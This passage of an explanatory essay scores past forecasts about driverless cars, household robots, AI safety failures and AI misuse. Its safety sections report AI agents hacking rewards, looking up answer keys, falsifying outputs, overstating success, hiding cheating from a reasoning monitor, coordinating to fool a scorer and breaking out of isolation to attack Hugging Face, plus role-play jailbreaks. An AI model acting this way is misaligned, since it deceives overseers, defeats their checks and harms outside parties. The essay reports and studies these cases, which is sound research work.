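One of his dates did fail, at least on an ordinary reading. He predicted that no taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points would exist before 2032, even in a restricted part of one city. He accepts that Waymo had something that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco eight years sooner, but he doesn't count it because remote staff help the cars when they get stuck. The staff can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or turn left instead of right, though they don't steer it. Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 for tasks like shutting a door that a passenger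 left open.

Brooks wrote in January 2026 that this remote help was believed to come every few miles. The California data suggest it is much rarer. Hubbard reports 161,824 stops for remote assistance in 33.3 million miles between July and September 2026, or about one every 200 miles. That is four stops per 100 rides, so at least 96% of rides had none. The figure may leave out advice that a car received without stopping, but a service with so little help seems to count as a driverless taxi.

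Brooks has a better objection, which is that his forecast required "arbitrary pick-up", while Waymo chooses where to collect him and rarely drops him right at his house. Still, most passengers would say that the service he expected in 2032 or later had arrived by 2024. A carmaker that had promised it for 2021 was closer on this forecast than Brooks was.

He also wrongly expected cities to make room for driverless cars before the cars could handle ordinary streets. He predicted special motorway lanes from 2021 and central districts closed to human drivers from 2027. Neither has happened, and the cars can now handle ordinary streets. In 2022 he admitted that he had assumed other people would see the problem his way and work on it.

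Brooks predicted the order of progress in robots and language much better than the researchers surveyed in 2016, who expected machines to fold laundry before they could write a school essay. He put a good conversational agent before every robot on his list, with a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2023 and a product in 2025. After that he expected a robot that could carry a parcel from a van to inside the front door, then one that could get around almost any American home, then one that could help an elderly person wash and get out of bed.

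He doesn't think chatbots have fully met his standard, which included long-term memory of a conversation as well as fluent talk. But none of the robots has arrived, so his predicted order holds either way. His decades of building robots probably helped him get it right. He didn't foresee how conversation would come, and says he had no idea language models would be AI's next big thing.

### OpenAI's housework robot

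In its 2016 goals, OpenAI aimed to get an off-the-shelf robot to do basic housework, but it gave no date. Other researchers already had methods for particular chores, and OpenAI believed that learning algorithms could eventually become reliable enough for a general-purpose robot. A robot vacuum cleaner can't count as success, since iRobot had been selling them since 2002.

The robotics team eventually concentrated on a single human-like hand. It trained the controlling network by reinforcement learning in a simulator and varied the simulation, for example by changing the friction or the size of the object, so that the network could handle the real world as one more variation. The hand could turn a block to a requested position in July 2018, and it solved a Rubik's Cube in October 2019.

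Sutskever had promised that feat, or a similar one, within six months of June 2017, so it came almost two years late. It was also narrower than it sounded, because a conventional program worked out which faces to turn and the network learned only how to turn them without dropping the cube. After the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice, the hand finished the hardest scrambles in 20% of attempts and easier ones in 60%.

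OpenAI closed its robotics team in October 2020. Wojciech Zaremba, who had led it, later said the company could make faster progress in fields with plenty of data. OpenAI has since returned to robotics, but it hasn't met its housework goal.

### Why physical work took longer

One reason is the harm that mistakes can cause. Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described progress to Patel as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, and one that works 99% of the time has two. He thinks each further nine takes as much work as the one before, and that his team added two or three in five years.

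Waymo's 33.3 million miles show why driverless cars need so many nines of reliability. If its cars had made a dangerous error in one mile out of every thousand, which is three nines, they would have made about 33,000 in those three months. With six nines, they would have made about 33. Waymo reported 201 collisions, including even the lightest contact. A chatbot that is right 99% of the time is already useful, because its user can usually ignore a bad answer and ask again. Karpathy points out that errors in some other software can be more serious, since a single one can expose the personal data of millions of people.

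The last nines of reliability are hard to reach because they depend on handling rare situations. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. The cars could treat a dark light as a stop sign, but they sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm. So many requests arrived at once that the replies were delayed, and stationary cars blocked junctions. A month earlier, Brooks had stood in the road outside his house to stop an empty Waymo that tried three times to squeeze past a lorry with a nine-foot load hanging off its lift. A human driver would have seen the problem and turned round.

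Robots also have far less data to learn from. People had already written the text that language models train on, but nobody had kept a comparable record of what hands feel and do. Developers must either collect this data by guiding robots through tasks in real time or use simulations, which get friction and contact slightly wrong. Brooks argues that companies are collecting the wrong data because they neglect forces. People often grip things they can't see and use their elbows and hips to help carry parcels.

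Household robots also face hardware problems. Brooks wrote in 2018 that the robot hands in wide use hadn't improved in 40 years. In 2026 he reported good progress with suction grippers but very little with fingers. Cutting a walking robot's power in an emergency can make it fall on somebody. A lighter robot is safer, but it can't support an elderly person. Brooks sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial reason to criticize robots with legs, but their makers acknowledge these problems too.

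Hardware also slows adoption once a machine works. A company can offer a new language model to millions of people within days, but Waymo has to buy and equip every car. It borrowed $5 billion in 2026 and plans to use some of the money to expand its fleet to 20,000 cars by the end of 2027.

### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec offered a more general explanation in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He observed that computers could match adults at draughts or intelligence tests fairly easily, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. Moravec's paradox is that tasks that are easy for people can be hard for machines, and vice versa. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been refining sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so these skills are extremely sophisticated and we use them without noticing. Abstract reasoning is recent, and we find it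 hard because we aren't very good at it.

Karpathy similarly notes that a newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes. It can't have learned to do that by trial and error, so evolution must have built most of the skill in.

The surveyed researchers expected machines to fold laundry decades before proving publishable theorems, but the theorems came first. Anyone who had taken Moravec's paradox seriously would have doubted that forecast, because folding a shirt is easy for an adult and the paradox holds that tasks easy for people are often hard for machines.

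The paradox is a much worse guide to the order in which AI mastered mental tasks. Proving a new theorem is harder for people than writing a school essay, and formal mathematics is a more recent invention than telling a story or arguing a case, so the paradox suggests that theorems should have come first. But AI wrote good essays in 2023 and began routinely proving publishable theorems in 2026. Conventional programs were proving simple theorems in the 1950s, which a defender could cite in the paradox's favor, but those programs didn't lead to the systems that do research mathematics now.

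Perception is also a problem for Moravec's evolutionary argument. Sight and hearing are ancient skills, yet by 2017 neural networks could label photographs and transcribe telephone calls about as well as people, years before they could write an essay. The supply of examples explains this order better. Researchers had millions of labelled photographs and long recordings with transcripts, then a vast amount of text, and later mathematical problems with answers that a computer could check. They had no such supply for folding shirts. The evolutionary argument may still explain why a robot needs so much practice, but it would have been a poor guide to the order in which AI mastered tasks that need no body.

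### Whether robots are catching up

Developers build some recent robots the way they build computer agents, by starting from a model pretrained on text and pictures and training it further, in this case on robot movements. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that a wheeled robot running its π0.5 model could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in its training data.

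Patel argued to Karpathy that self-driving teams had spent years on basic perception and common sense, such as understanding a person who is waving a car down, and that newer models get much of this from pretraining. Karpathy wasn't sure how much they get that way. If Patel is right, the lack of language models held back household robots, as it did web agents, and the robots' slow progress before 2023 is weak evidence of how fast they are improving now.

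Brooks is unconvinced, and wrote in mid-2026 that no laboratory had yet demonstrated a robot that could get around an ordinary home, with its steps and clutter. He regards most videos of humanoid robots as theatre, filmed in homes with wide, clear walkways. A wheeled robot tidying a bedroom doesn't show that robots can handle steps, but it is some evidence against the idea that they can work only in rooms they have practised in.

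The driverless car gives a rough idea of how long household robots might take. About ten years passed between Karpathy's perfect ride and a service that covered much of San Francisco. The same gap after the tidying demonstrations of 2025 would end in 2035, the earliest date Brooks gave for an affordable robot that can get around the home. The gap could be shorter for robots, because a dropped plate matters less than a crash, or longer, because homes vary more than roads and have no traffic rules.

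## Scoring forecasts of how AI systems themselves would fail

Waymo's cars struggled with the dark traffic lights because the situation was unusual and people couldn't answer the cars' requests quickly enough. AI researchers had been warning about both kinds of problem since 2016. But they seldom gave dates, so most of what they wrote counts as warnings rather than forecasts.

### Five accidents with a cleaning robot

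Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, drew up the best-known list. The six researchers, from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, left deliberate attacks aside and wrote about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers didn't intend. They illustrated five kinds with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
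- Reward hacking: the robot gets its reward for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision or covers the mess up.
- Poor oversight: people can't check every decision, so the robot has to learn from a few answers that it may bin a sweet wrapper but not a phone.
- Unsafe exploration: while trying out ways to mop, the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Failure in new conditions: the robot cleans a factory the way it learned to clean an office, which is dangerous there.

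The vase is harder to protect than it looks. A designer can subtract points for breaking it, but an office contains too many breakable things to list. A more general approach is to penalise all change:

reward = progress on the task − penalty × difference between the room now and the room at the start

A robot with this reward would also try to stop everyone else from changing the room. The reward could instead be based on how the room differs from how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. That avoids the problem, but "doing nothing" is hard to define. For example, a robot that suddenly stops moving while carrying a heavy box may drop it. Amodei and colleagues offered such ideas as starting points for research.

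*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gave no dates for the five accidents it described. Google's blog post about the paper, *Bringing precision to AI safety* (2016), called them "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems". The list is therefore both a warning and a research agenda.

In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), Amodei and colleagues expected safety problems to grow as researchers used more RL, built more complex agents and gave them more autonomy. They thought an agent might have to be quite sophisticated to hack its reward in a dangerous way. They wrote that systems that only made recommendations to people had "relatively limited potential to cause harm". This implied that serious accidents would come late, and from systems that act.

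### Bostrom's confined machine

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was about a machine far more intelligent than people. One proposal for making such a machine safe was to confine it, watch how it behaved, and release it only if it was friendly and cooperative. *Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser, 2021) quotes Bostrom's objection that a friendly AI and an unfriendly one would both behave well in confinement, because both would benefit from being released. The unfriendly one would keep cooperating until it was strong enough to win, and then attack without warning. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn.

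This is also a conditional warning, because it applies only to an AI strong enough to expect to win. But Bostrom did describe a sequence. He thought that smarter systems would at first be safer and people would learn to trust them, but that past some point, greater intelligence would make the systems more dangerous.

The treacherous turn is hard to score because good behaviour is consistent with both a safe system and one that is waiting until it can misbehave successfully. Open misbehaviour by a weak system is easier to interpret. It suggests that the system isn't hiding its aims very well, though it is little evidence of what a stronger system would do.

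### Chatbots failed first

Most people first encountered AI failures in chatbots rather than robots. Chatbots sometimes invented facts. The film-subtitle network of 2015 had already produced the answer that a spider has three legs, but such errors hardly mattered until people relied on the answers. In June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release, a judge in New York fined two lawyers $5,000 over a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up. None of the five accidents describes invented facts well. The closest is poor oversight, since the people who rated a chatbot's answers in training couldn't check every fact.

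Easily bypassed safeguards appeared just as early. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users were getting round its refusals by asking it to play a character. Paul Christiano, one of the six researchers behind the 2016 list, deserves some credit here. By his own later account, he wrote in 2016 that the first sign of serious problems would probably be systems going wrong on inputs that someone had designed to make them fail. (The harm that people do with such tricks is a matter of misuse.)

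Flattery was the third early failure. By 2023 researchers had found that language models tended to agree with the views users expressed. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it praised users too much. Flattery does fit the 2016 list, as a mild form of reward hacking, because people sometimes reward a model for telling them they are right.

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, complained that few studies had tested such lists of problems against real deployments and disasters. The criticism seems fair, since this list has no obvious place for invented facts. Still, the order the list implied held up. The failures of systems that only talk came first and were mostly mild, and the alarming failures came later, from agents.

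### Reward hacking, from boats to answer keys

In December 2016, six months after the list appeared, OpenAI described an agent that was supposed to win a boat race in a video game. The agent could score more by driving in circles and collecting bonuses, so it never finished. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) includes the boat among its early examples, along with a simulated claw that hovered in front of a ball, which made the person judging it think it had grabbed the ball.

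These systems found their tricks more or less by accident, and training reinforced whatever scored well. By contrast, many language models later trained with RL wrote that they were about to cheat. During training, one OpenAI model worked out how to pass a test without doing the work, then wrote, "Let's hack."

Asking a model not to cheat made little difference in a mid-2025 test by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The model hacked its reward in 80% of attempts, and the figure was still 80% when the instructions included "Please do not cheat". It rose to 95% when METR asked the model to use only the methods that the task's designer probably intended.

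By 2026 the cheating had become more elaborate. Rogero, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group long worried about catastrophe from AI, collects several cases:

- METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack its reward in about 80% of attempts on one early set of programming tasks.
- Anthropic found that the same model sometimes worked out which test it was taking and looked for the answer key. It succeeded twice and failed 16 times.
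- The coding company Cursor reviewed 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a programming test, and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved a known solution.
- The research group Transluce examined real users' coding sessions and found agents overstating their success or weakening the checks on their work. Nearly 2% of the sessions contained a severe case.

Amodei and colleagues were right that more capable agents would hack their rewards in more dangerous ways. It is unclear whether such agents also do it more often. Cursor's data suggest that they generally do, except for the GPT models, but another benchmark found less cheating among more capable models. Rogero reports both results, although the second doesn't help MIRI's case.

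Two later findings make the problem look worse than it did in the 2016 list. OpenAI researchers used a monitor to read a model's written reasoning and penalised the cheating it found, but the model learned to cheat without writing about it. Anthropic found that a model which learned to hack rewards also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Telling the model during training that the hacks were allowed reduced these other behaviours, though nobody fully understands why.

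### The Hugging Face break-in

The most serious known case began on 8 July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another. Some of their tasks were accidentally impossible.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They set up joint projects to fool the program that would score them. About 700 later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal answers.

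Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, notes in a summary with the same title that the agents had a general way to cheat within four hours. But they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained by cheating. METR understands that OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the cheat would have worked without any attack.

The agents also organised themselves to a degree few people had predicted. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. More than 7% of the records the investigators examined contained some falsified output, though only in small tests that were easy to notice. The agents were mostly trying to deceive the automated scorer and rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

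These findings have limits. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and read about 1,300 records, largely with help from AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They couldn't question the unreleased model behind most of the activity because OpenAI had deactivated it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for a review of only 7 to 13 July. Agents had already been using unauthorised message boards in training since May.

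OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. On the forum LessWrong, one commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* argued that nobody should call such a report independent. METR says that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it. The conclusions are unflattering to OpenAI, which makes it easier to believe that the redactions didn't change them.

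The break-in was one of many incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic had described agents escaping confinement to cheat on tasks, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

### An experiment on how cheating spreads

An incident can't show whether the agents would have cheated without each other's example. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The agent could honestly submit a correct program that failed the test, report the fault, or cheat by writing code just to pass the test, which the instructions forbade.

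Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams, where each could see what its teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. They may have learned how to cheat from the record, as well as taking it as a sign that cheating was allowed. In networks of 256 agents, where nothing was labelled as accepted or rejected, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

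The wording of the instructions also had a large effect. In the first round, before there was any teammate's work to copy, 33% of the team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when their instructions included this sentence. When Vaid removed it from the team instructions, agents with an empty record cheated in 4 of 68. This is close to the failure Amodei and colleagues described, in which designers specify the wrong objective.

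The experiments were narrow in scope. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and many of the results come from a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the fault in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But an earlier Claude model did badly in another group's study, so the ranking of models may depend on the set-up. The cheating also didn't always last, as all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule on a second problem.

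Even so, the results suggest a gap in the 2016 warnings, which described the cleaning robot working alone. A developer who tested one of Vaid's agents alone would have concluded that it seldom cheated.

### How the warnings score

| Expected failure | Kind of statement | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Failure in new conditions | Undated warning | Yes, in medical scans by 2018 |
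| Reward hacking | Undated warning | Yes, in a game in 2016 and in programming by 2025 |
| Poor oversight | Undated warning | Yes, in flattery by 2023 and in agents' work by 2026 |
| Side effects | Undated warning | Yes, in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 |
| Unsafe exploration | Undated warning | Partly, in a system crash in July 2026 |
| A confined AI gets out | Conditional warning | Yes, by July 2026 |
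| An AI that seemed cooperative turns on its makers | Conditional warning | Not seen |

In the medical case, networks learned to spot pneumonia in chest scans. Some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others, so the networks learned to recognise the hospital, and they did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

The forecast of unsafe exploration is rated only "partly". Rogero describes how OpenAI's models exploited one of the company's internal systems for over two months during training, until it crashed in early July. The models did real damage while still learning, but they were looking for weaknesses to exploit, whereas Amodei and colleagues were thinking of an agent that tries something without knowing it is dangerous. Robots have had less chance to make mistakes like putting a mop in a socket, partly because developers do so much of their training in simulation.

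This is a good record, but less impressive than it looks from the number of warnings that came true. An undated warning can come true or stay open, but it can't be proved wrong. Several of the confirming cases also come from the same few months at one company. The forecast that danger would grow with RL, complexity and autonomy is better evidence of foresight, because it would have been wrong if chatbots had caused the worst accidents and agents had been harmless.

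Bostrom was right to doubt that confinement would hold, but the break-in doesn't look much like a treacherous turn. The agents weren't waiting until they were strong enough to win, their target was a scoring program rather than their makers, and they had been misbehaving for months. Bostrom expected systems to seem safer as they got smarter, but people who read the records of 2026 had plenty of warning. A defender can reply that he was describing a much stronger machine, and that the events of 2026 don't rule out such a machine.

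On LessWrong, one reader of METR's findings wrote that the broad pattern "was already predicted long ago", but admitted to not having accurately predicted the details, such as agents recruiting others to sacrifice their own chances. The same seems roughly true of the safety writers as a group.

### Did the early writers expect AI to misunderstand people?

A robot that breaks a vase to save time seems to lack common sense. By 2023 GPT-4 had a good deal of it and usually did what people meant rather than what they literally said. This started an argument about whether the early safety writers had been wrong.

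In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that GPT-4 should have made Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of MIRI more optimistic. He said they had expected it to be hard to write down what people value in a form that a machine could use. Barnett thought GPT-4 came close to providing this, because anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and get an answer nearly as reliable as an ordinary person's. He asked readers not to take him as saying that the three had expected an advanced AI to fail to understand human values.

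In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene in the film *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He said that, as fictional depictions of AI go, "this is pretty realistic". The first difficulty he named was that Mickey's instructions left out other things Mickey cared about, most of which GPT-4 would have filled in.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to model such things accurately. He thought the hard part was making it care about them, because a machine can predict exactly what people would approve of and still pursue something else. On this view, the complexity of human wishes matters because it makes a machine's motives unlikely to match them by chance. Another reply in the discussion compared consulting GPT-4 to phoning a stranger and asking what is good, which anyone can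 do but which doesn't make a powerful AI act on the answer.

MIRI did not simply expect AI to be too stupid to understand people. In a MIRI paper from the time, Soares warned that even a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended".

Barnett's point about timing was stronger. He quotes one of Yudkowsky's colleagues as conceding that neither of them had expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match people at general science. If machines learned to understand language only just before they became dangerous, there would be little time to use that understanding to make them safe. Bostrom also expected machines to understand language later than they did, which made the problem of stating goals seem harder than it turned out to be. Rohin Shah, who joined the field in late 2017, has said that he first saw the problem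 as constructing a formula for an AI to maximise, and that this was clearly wrong in hindsight.

Christiano seems to have been closer to the truth. He says he expected AI to become good at predicting what people would rate highly long before it was catastrophically dangerous, and that he wrote this repeatedly at the time, which readers can check. He also says that by 2017 he expected training on human feedback to work pretty well with language models. By his account, this showed in his choice of projects and in discussions at OpenAI, "though not clearly in my public writing". He did help to develop the method in 2017, but this second forecast deserves only partial credit, because a forecast recalled years later is weaker evidence than one recorded at the time.

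The Hugging Face break-in supports the view that motives are the harder problem. Unlike Mickey's broom, which had no idea that Mickey would object to a flood, many of the agents recognised that attacking another company was outside their assigned task, and they joined in anyway. But their motive was simply to get a passing score, which is what training had rewarded.

### Whether the main risk from RL is still ahead

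In 2018 and 2019, Christiano expected RL to take up most of the computing power in training, as it had for AlphaZero, and he worried that RL over long tasks would make systems both more capable and harder to control. In 2023, when chatbots needed only a little RL, he acknowledged that his forecast had clearly been wrong. He was "still scared of RL", though, and thought it might well become more important.

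The concession may have come too early, because reasoning models and agents have since made RL a much larger part of training. Rogero also describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, studied what a model does when it believes its instructions and its grader conflict. OpenAI's o3 strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as training went on. Christiano had feared this kind of effect, although here it appeared in a test rather than in a disaster.

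Some safety researchers go further and treat language models as largely irrelevant. They worry about a future AI that would learn mainly by RL and planning, somewhat as a brain does, and they don't think a chatbot's good behavior is much evidence of how such an AI would behave. A critic has objected that these researchers invented the machine because it was worrying. The objection has some force, since nobody has built such a machine and its absence isn't evidence for or against the forecast. But companies are trying to build agents that learn continually from experience, so the worry isn't purely hypothetical.

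In autumn 2018, Christiano made two dated forecasts, neither of which can be scored until 2028. He gave a 7.5% chance that reinforcement learning on short tasks would produce transformative AI by 2028, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. He gave another 7.5% chance that models would be capable enough by then but companies would need five to ten more years to put them to full use.

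## Scoring forecasts of how people would misuse AI

An AI system that works as its designers intended can still do harm if a fraudster, a hacker or a secret policeman uses it. Twenty-six researchers from universities, think tanks, security companies and OpenAI published the period's fullest attempt to predict such misuse, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al.), in February 2018. The report covers only technology that researchers had already demonstrated or that seemed plausible within five years.

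That gives a loose deadline of February 2023. Brundage and colleagues wrote that their scenarios weren't definitive forecasts, because some might prove impossible in five years and others might be possible but never happen. They also described what to expect if nobody developed adequate defences, so most of the scenarios are conditional warnings. It helps to ask separately whether each one happened, when, and how large it became compared with other misuse, because the answers often differ. Fake videos of politicians arrived within the five years, but they have done much less measurable damage than sexual fakes of women and girls.

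### Why AI would help attackers

Brundage and colleagues based their forecasts on properties that AI systems share. Once trained, a system can often do a task more cheaply than a person, and copies of it can do the task many times. It may do some things better than anyone can, and it lets attackers stay anonymous and avoid facing their victims. New methods spread fast because researchers publish them and others reproduce them within weeks. AI systems also have weaknesses; altered photographs can fool a neural network, for example.

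The researchers concluded that existing attacks would get cheaper, so more people would carry them out, more often and against more targets. They also expected some new attacks, such as convincingly imitating a particular person's voice. They thought the typical attack would become more effective, more precisely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit weaknesses in AI.

Their main example was phishing, which means sending messages that trick people into giving up money or information. In spear phishing, the attacker researches the victim and tailors the message. This works better but takes skilled labour. Suppose a tailored message costs a criminal $10 worth of time, and one in 100 brings in $500. The average message then brings in $5, so the criminal loses $5 on each one and will write only to unusually rich targets. If AI cuts the cost to ten cents, the average profit is $4.90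 per message, and it pays to write to everybody.

Brundage and colleagues divided the threats into digital security (attacks on computers), physical security (attacks with drones and robots) and political security (surveillance, propaganda and deception). They illustrated each with a short story. In one, a robot works among a ministry's identical cleaning robots until it recognises the finance minister and blows her up. In another, police arrest a man because a "predictive civil disruption system" flagged him after he posted angry rants and ordered smoke bombs for a protest.

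### The 19 scenarios in December 2026

Besides the stories, Brundage and colleagues listed 19 scenarios. The table groups similar ones and adds sexual deepfakes, which they mentioned only in passing.

| Scenario | First documented case | Scale by 2023 | Scale by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored scam messages, faked voices and video calls | 2019 | Scattered cases | Common |
| Automated hacking and discovery of software flaws | 2025, after minor uses | Little known | Rising quickly |
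| Automating criminals' routine work and choice of victims | 2025 | Little known | Several cases, total unknown |
| Humanlike bots overwhelming a website | No clear case | Unknown | Unknown |
| Corrupting an AI model through its training data | 2016 | Rare | Few known attacks |
| Copying a company's model by questioning it | 2025, alleged | Little known | Millions of exchanges, alleged |
| Terrorists using commercial drones or driverless cars | Before 2018, with human pilots | Human pilots | No clear autonomous case |
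| Giving unskilled people skilled attackers' abilities | 2025 | Little known | Isolated physical attacks |
| Swarms, mass drone attacks and attacks beyond radio contact | 2020, disputed | Rare | Many drones with AI guidance in war |
| State surveillance to suppress dissent | 2017 | Very large in places | Widespread |
| Fake video or audio of leaders | 2022 | Scattered cases | Common, little measured effect |
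| Personalised propaganda and automatic selection of influencers | No clear large case | Unknown | Effects shown mainly in experiments |
| Flooding channels with false or distracting material | Before 2018, with simple bots | Common | Common, now with AI-written text |
| Manipulating what social media feeds show | Before 2018 | Common | Common |
| Sexual deepfakes (an aside, not a listed scenario) | 2017 | About 96,000 videos online | Millions of images |

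Excluding the last row, five of the 14 rows describe threats that had already begun when the report came out. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that some had, so on these five they deserve credit only for expecting growth. Three more threats had a first case within the five years, four had one later, and two still have no clear case. Grouping the rows differently would change these counts, but the researchers would still seem better at naming threats than at judging when they would arrive.

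Some of the smaller rows match the scenarios only loosely. In 2016 users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages, which is a crude way of corrupting a model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with its Claude models and train their own models on the answers. The 2018 scenario involved working out a model's parameters, but the purpose was similar. In January 2025 police in Las Vegas said a man who had blown up a truck outside a hotel had used ChatGPT in planning the attack, though this doesn't show that he needed it.

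### Sexual deepfakes

A deepfake is a video, picture or recording in which AI makes a real person appear to do or say something they didn't. The word comes from a Reddit user who began posting pornography with celebrities' faces in late 2017, while Brundage and colleagues were finishing their report. They discussed deepfakes in one paragraph, near the end of their section on political threats, where they treated the videos as an early sign that people might stop trusting what they see. They also noted that Reddit and other sites had begun to crack down on them.

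The 2018 report covered fake videos but included little about the people they were already hurting. Deeptrace, a company that tracked these videos, counted 14,678 online in 2019 and found that 96% were pornographic. Another company, Home Security Heroes, counted 95,820 in 2023, of which 98% were pornographic. Political deception, the use the 2018 report concentrated on, was a small part of the remainder.

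These counts leave out most still pictures and anything people share privately, and victims may never learn that a fake exists. Surveys fill some of these gaps. Umbach and colleagues (2024) questioned more than 16,000 people in ten countries, and 2.2%, or about one in 45, said that someone had made, shared or threatened to share a sexual deepfake of them. A few careless answers can distort such a low percentage, but a 2025 survey by Thorn, a child-safety charity, found a higher rate among young Americans, about one in 17.

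The fakes have also become much easier to make. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The Center counted images of people in swimwear as sexualised, so the images vary widely in severity. Even a tenth of that total would be many times the number of videos Deeptrace found in 2019.

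Sexual deepfakes were therefore among the first AI misuses to appear, and they probably have the most identifiable victims of any kind of synthetic media. Giving them too little attention is the 2018 report's clearest mistake in emphasis.

### Fraud by voice and text

Brundage and colleagues did much better on fraud. They warned that speech synthesis would let criminals impersonate people, and that chatbots might "perhaps eventually" pose as someone else in a video call. In March 2019 a British energy company sent about €220,000 to a fraudster who had phoned its chief executive and sounded like his boss in Germany. The Wall Street Journal reported the case, citing the company's insurer. The fraudster probably used AI, but nobody published a recording that could confirm it.

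The video call came in early 2024, about a year after the five years ended. A Hong Kong employee of the engineering company Arup joined a video meeting with what looked like the finance chief and several colleagues, all of them fake, and transferred about $25 million to the criminals.

AI-written text has probably affected more people, but it is harder to trace. The 2018 claim about spear phishing was that AI would let attackers combine the reach of ordinary phishing with the success rate of tailored emails. Heiding and colleagues (2024) tested this on 101 volunteers. Ordinary phishing emails got 12% of recipients to click on a link, while emails that an AI system had researched and written by itself got 54%, the same as emails by human experts. Each group had only about 25 people, so the AI and the experts may not be exactly equal, but the gap between 12% and 54% is large enough to support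 the claim.

The best figures on the scale of this misuse come from the FBI, which received reports of nearly $21 billion in internet crime losses in 2025. About 22,000 of the complaints mentioned AI, and their losses came to nearly $900 million, or about 4% of the total. The true share is probably higher, because victims usually can't tell whether AI wrote a message. There is also some bias toward overstating AI's role, since people fooled by a skilled human impersonator may prefer to blame a machine, and companies that sell deepfake detectors have a reason to publicise every case.

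### GPT-2 and the fear of fake text

OpenAI had a similar fear when it announced GPT-2 in February 2019, and withheld the full model "due to our concerns about malicious applications". It could imagine people using such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, and mass-produce spam and phishing.

OpenAI first published only a small version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and then released larger ones in May, August and November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's account of the policy, explains that the gaps allowed time to study risks and benefits as the models grew. A year earlier, Brundage and colleagues, including OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, had suggested that researchers consider delaying or limiting publication.

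Critics thought the danger was exaggerated. VentureBeat reported that several, including François Chollet, who created a popular programming library for neural networks, called the decision an "irresponsible, fear mongering PR tactic". Oren Etzioni, who ran another AI laboratory, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Clark replied that AI researchers would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and somebody had to create them.

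By November 2019 OpenAI had found "no strong evidence of misuse", though it conceded that it couldn't know about every threat. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. But readers rated the credibility of text from the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, at 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the model OpenAI had released in August. OpenAI's detector recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, which OpenAI considered too unreliable to use alone. For example, if one article in 100 were fake and the detector wrongly flagged 5% of the real ones, it would flag about five real articles for every fake it caught.

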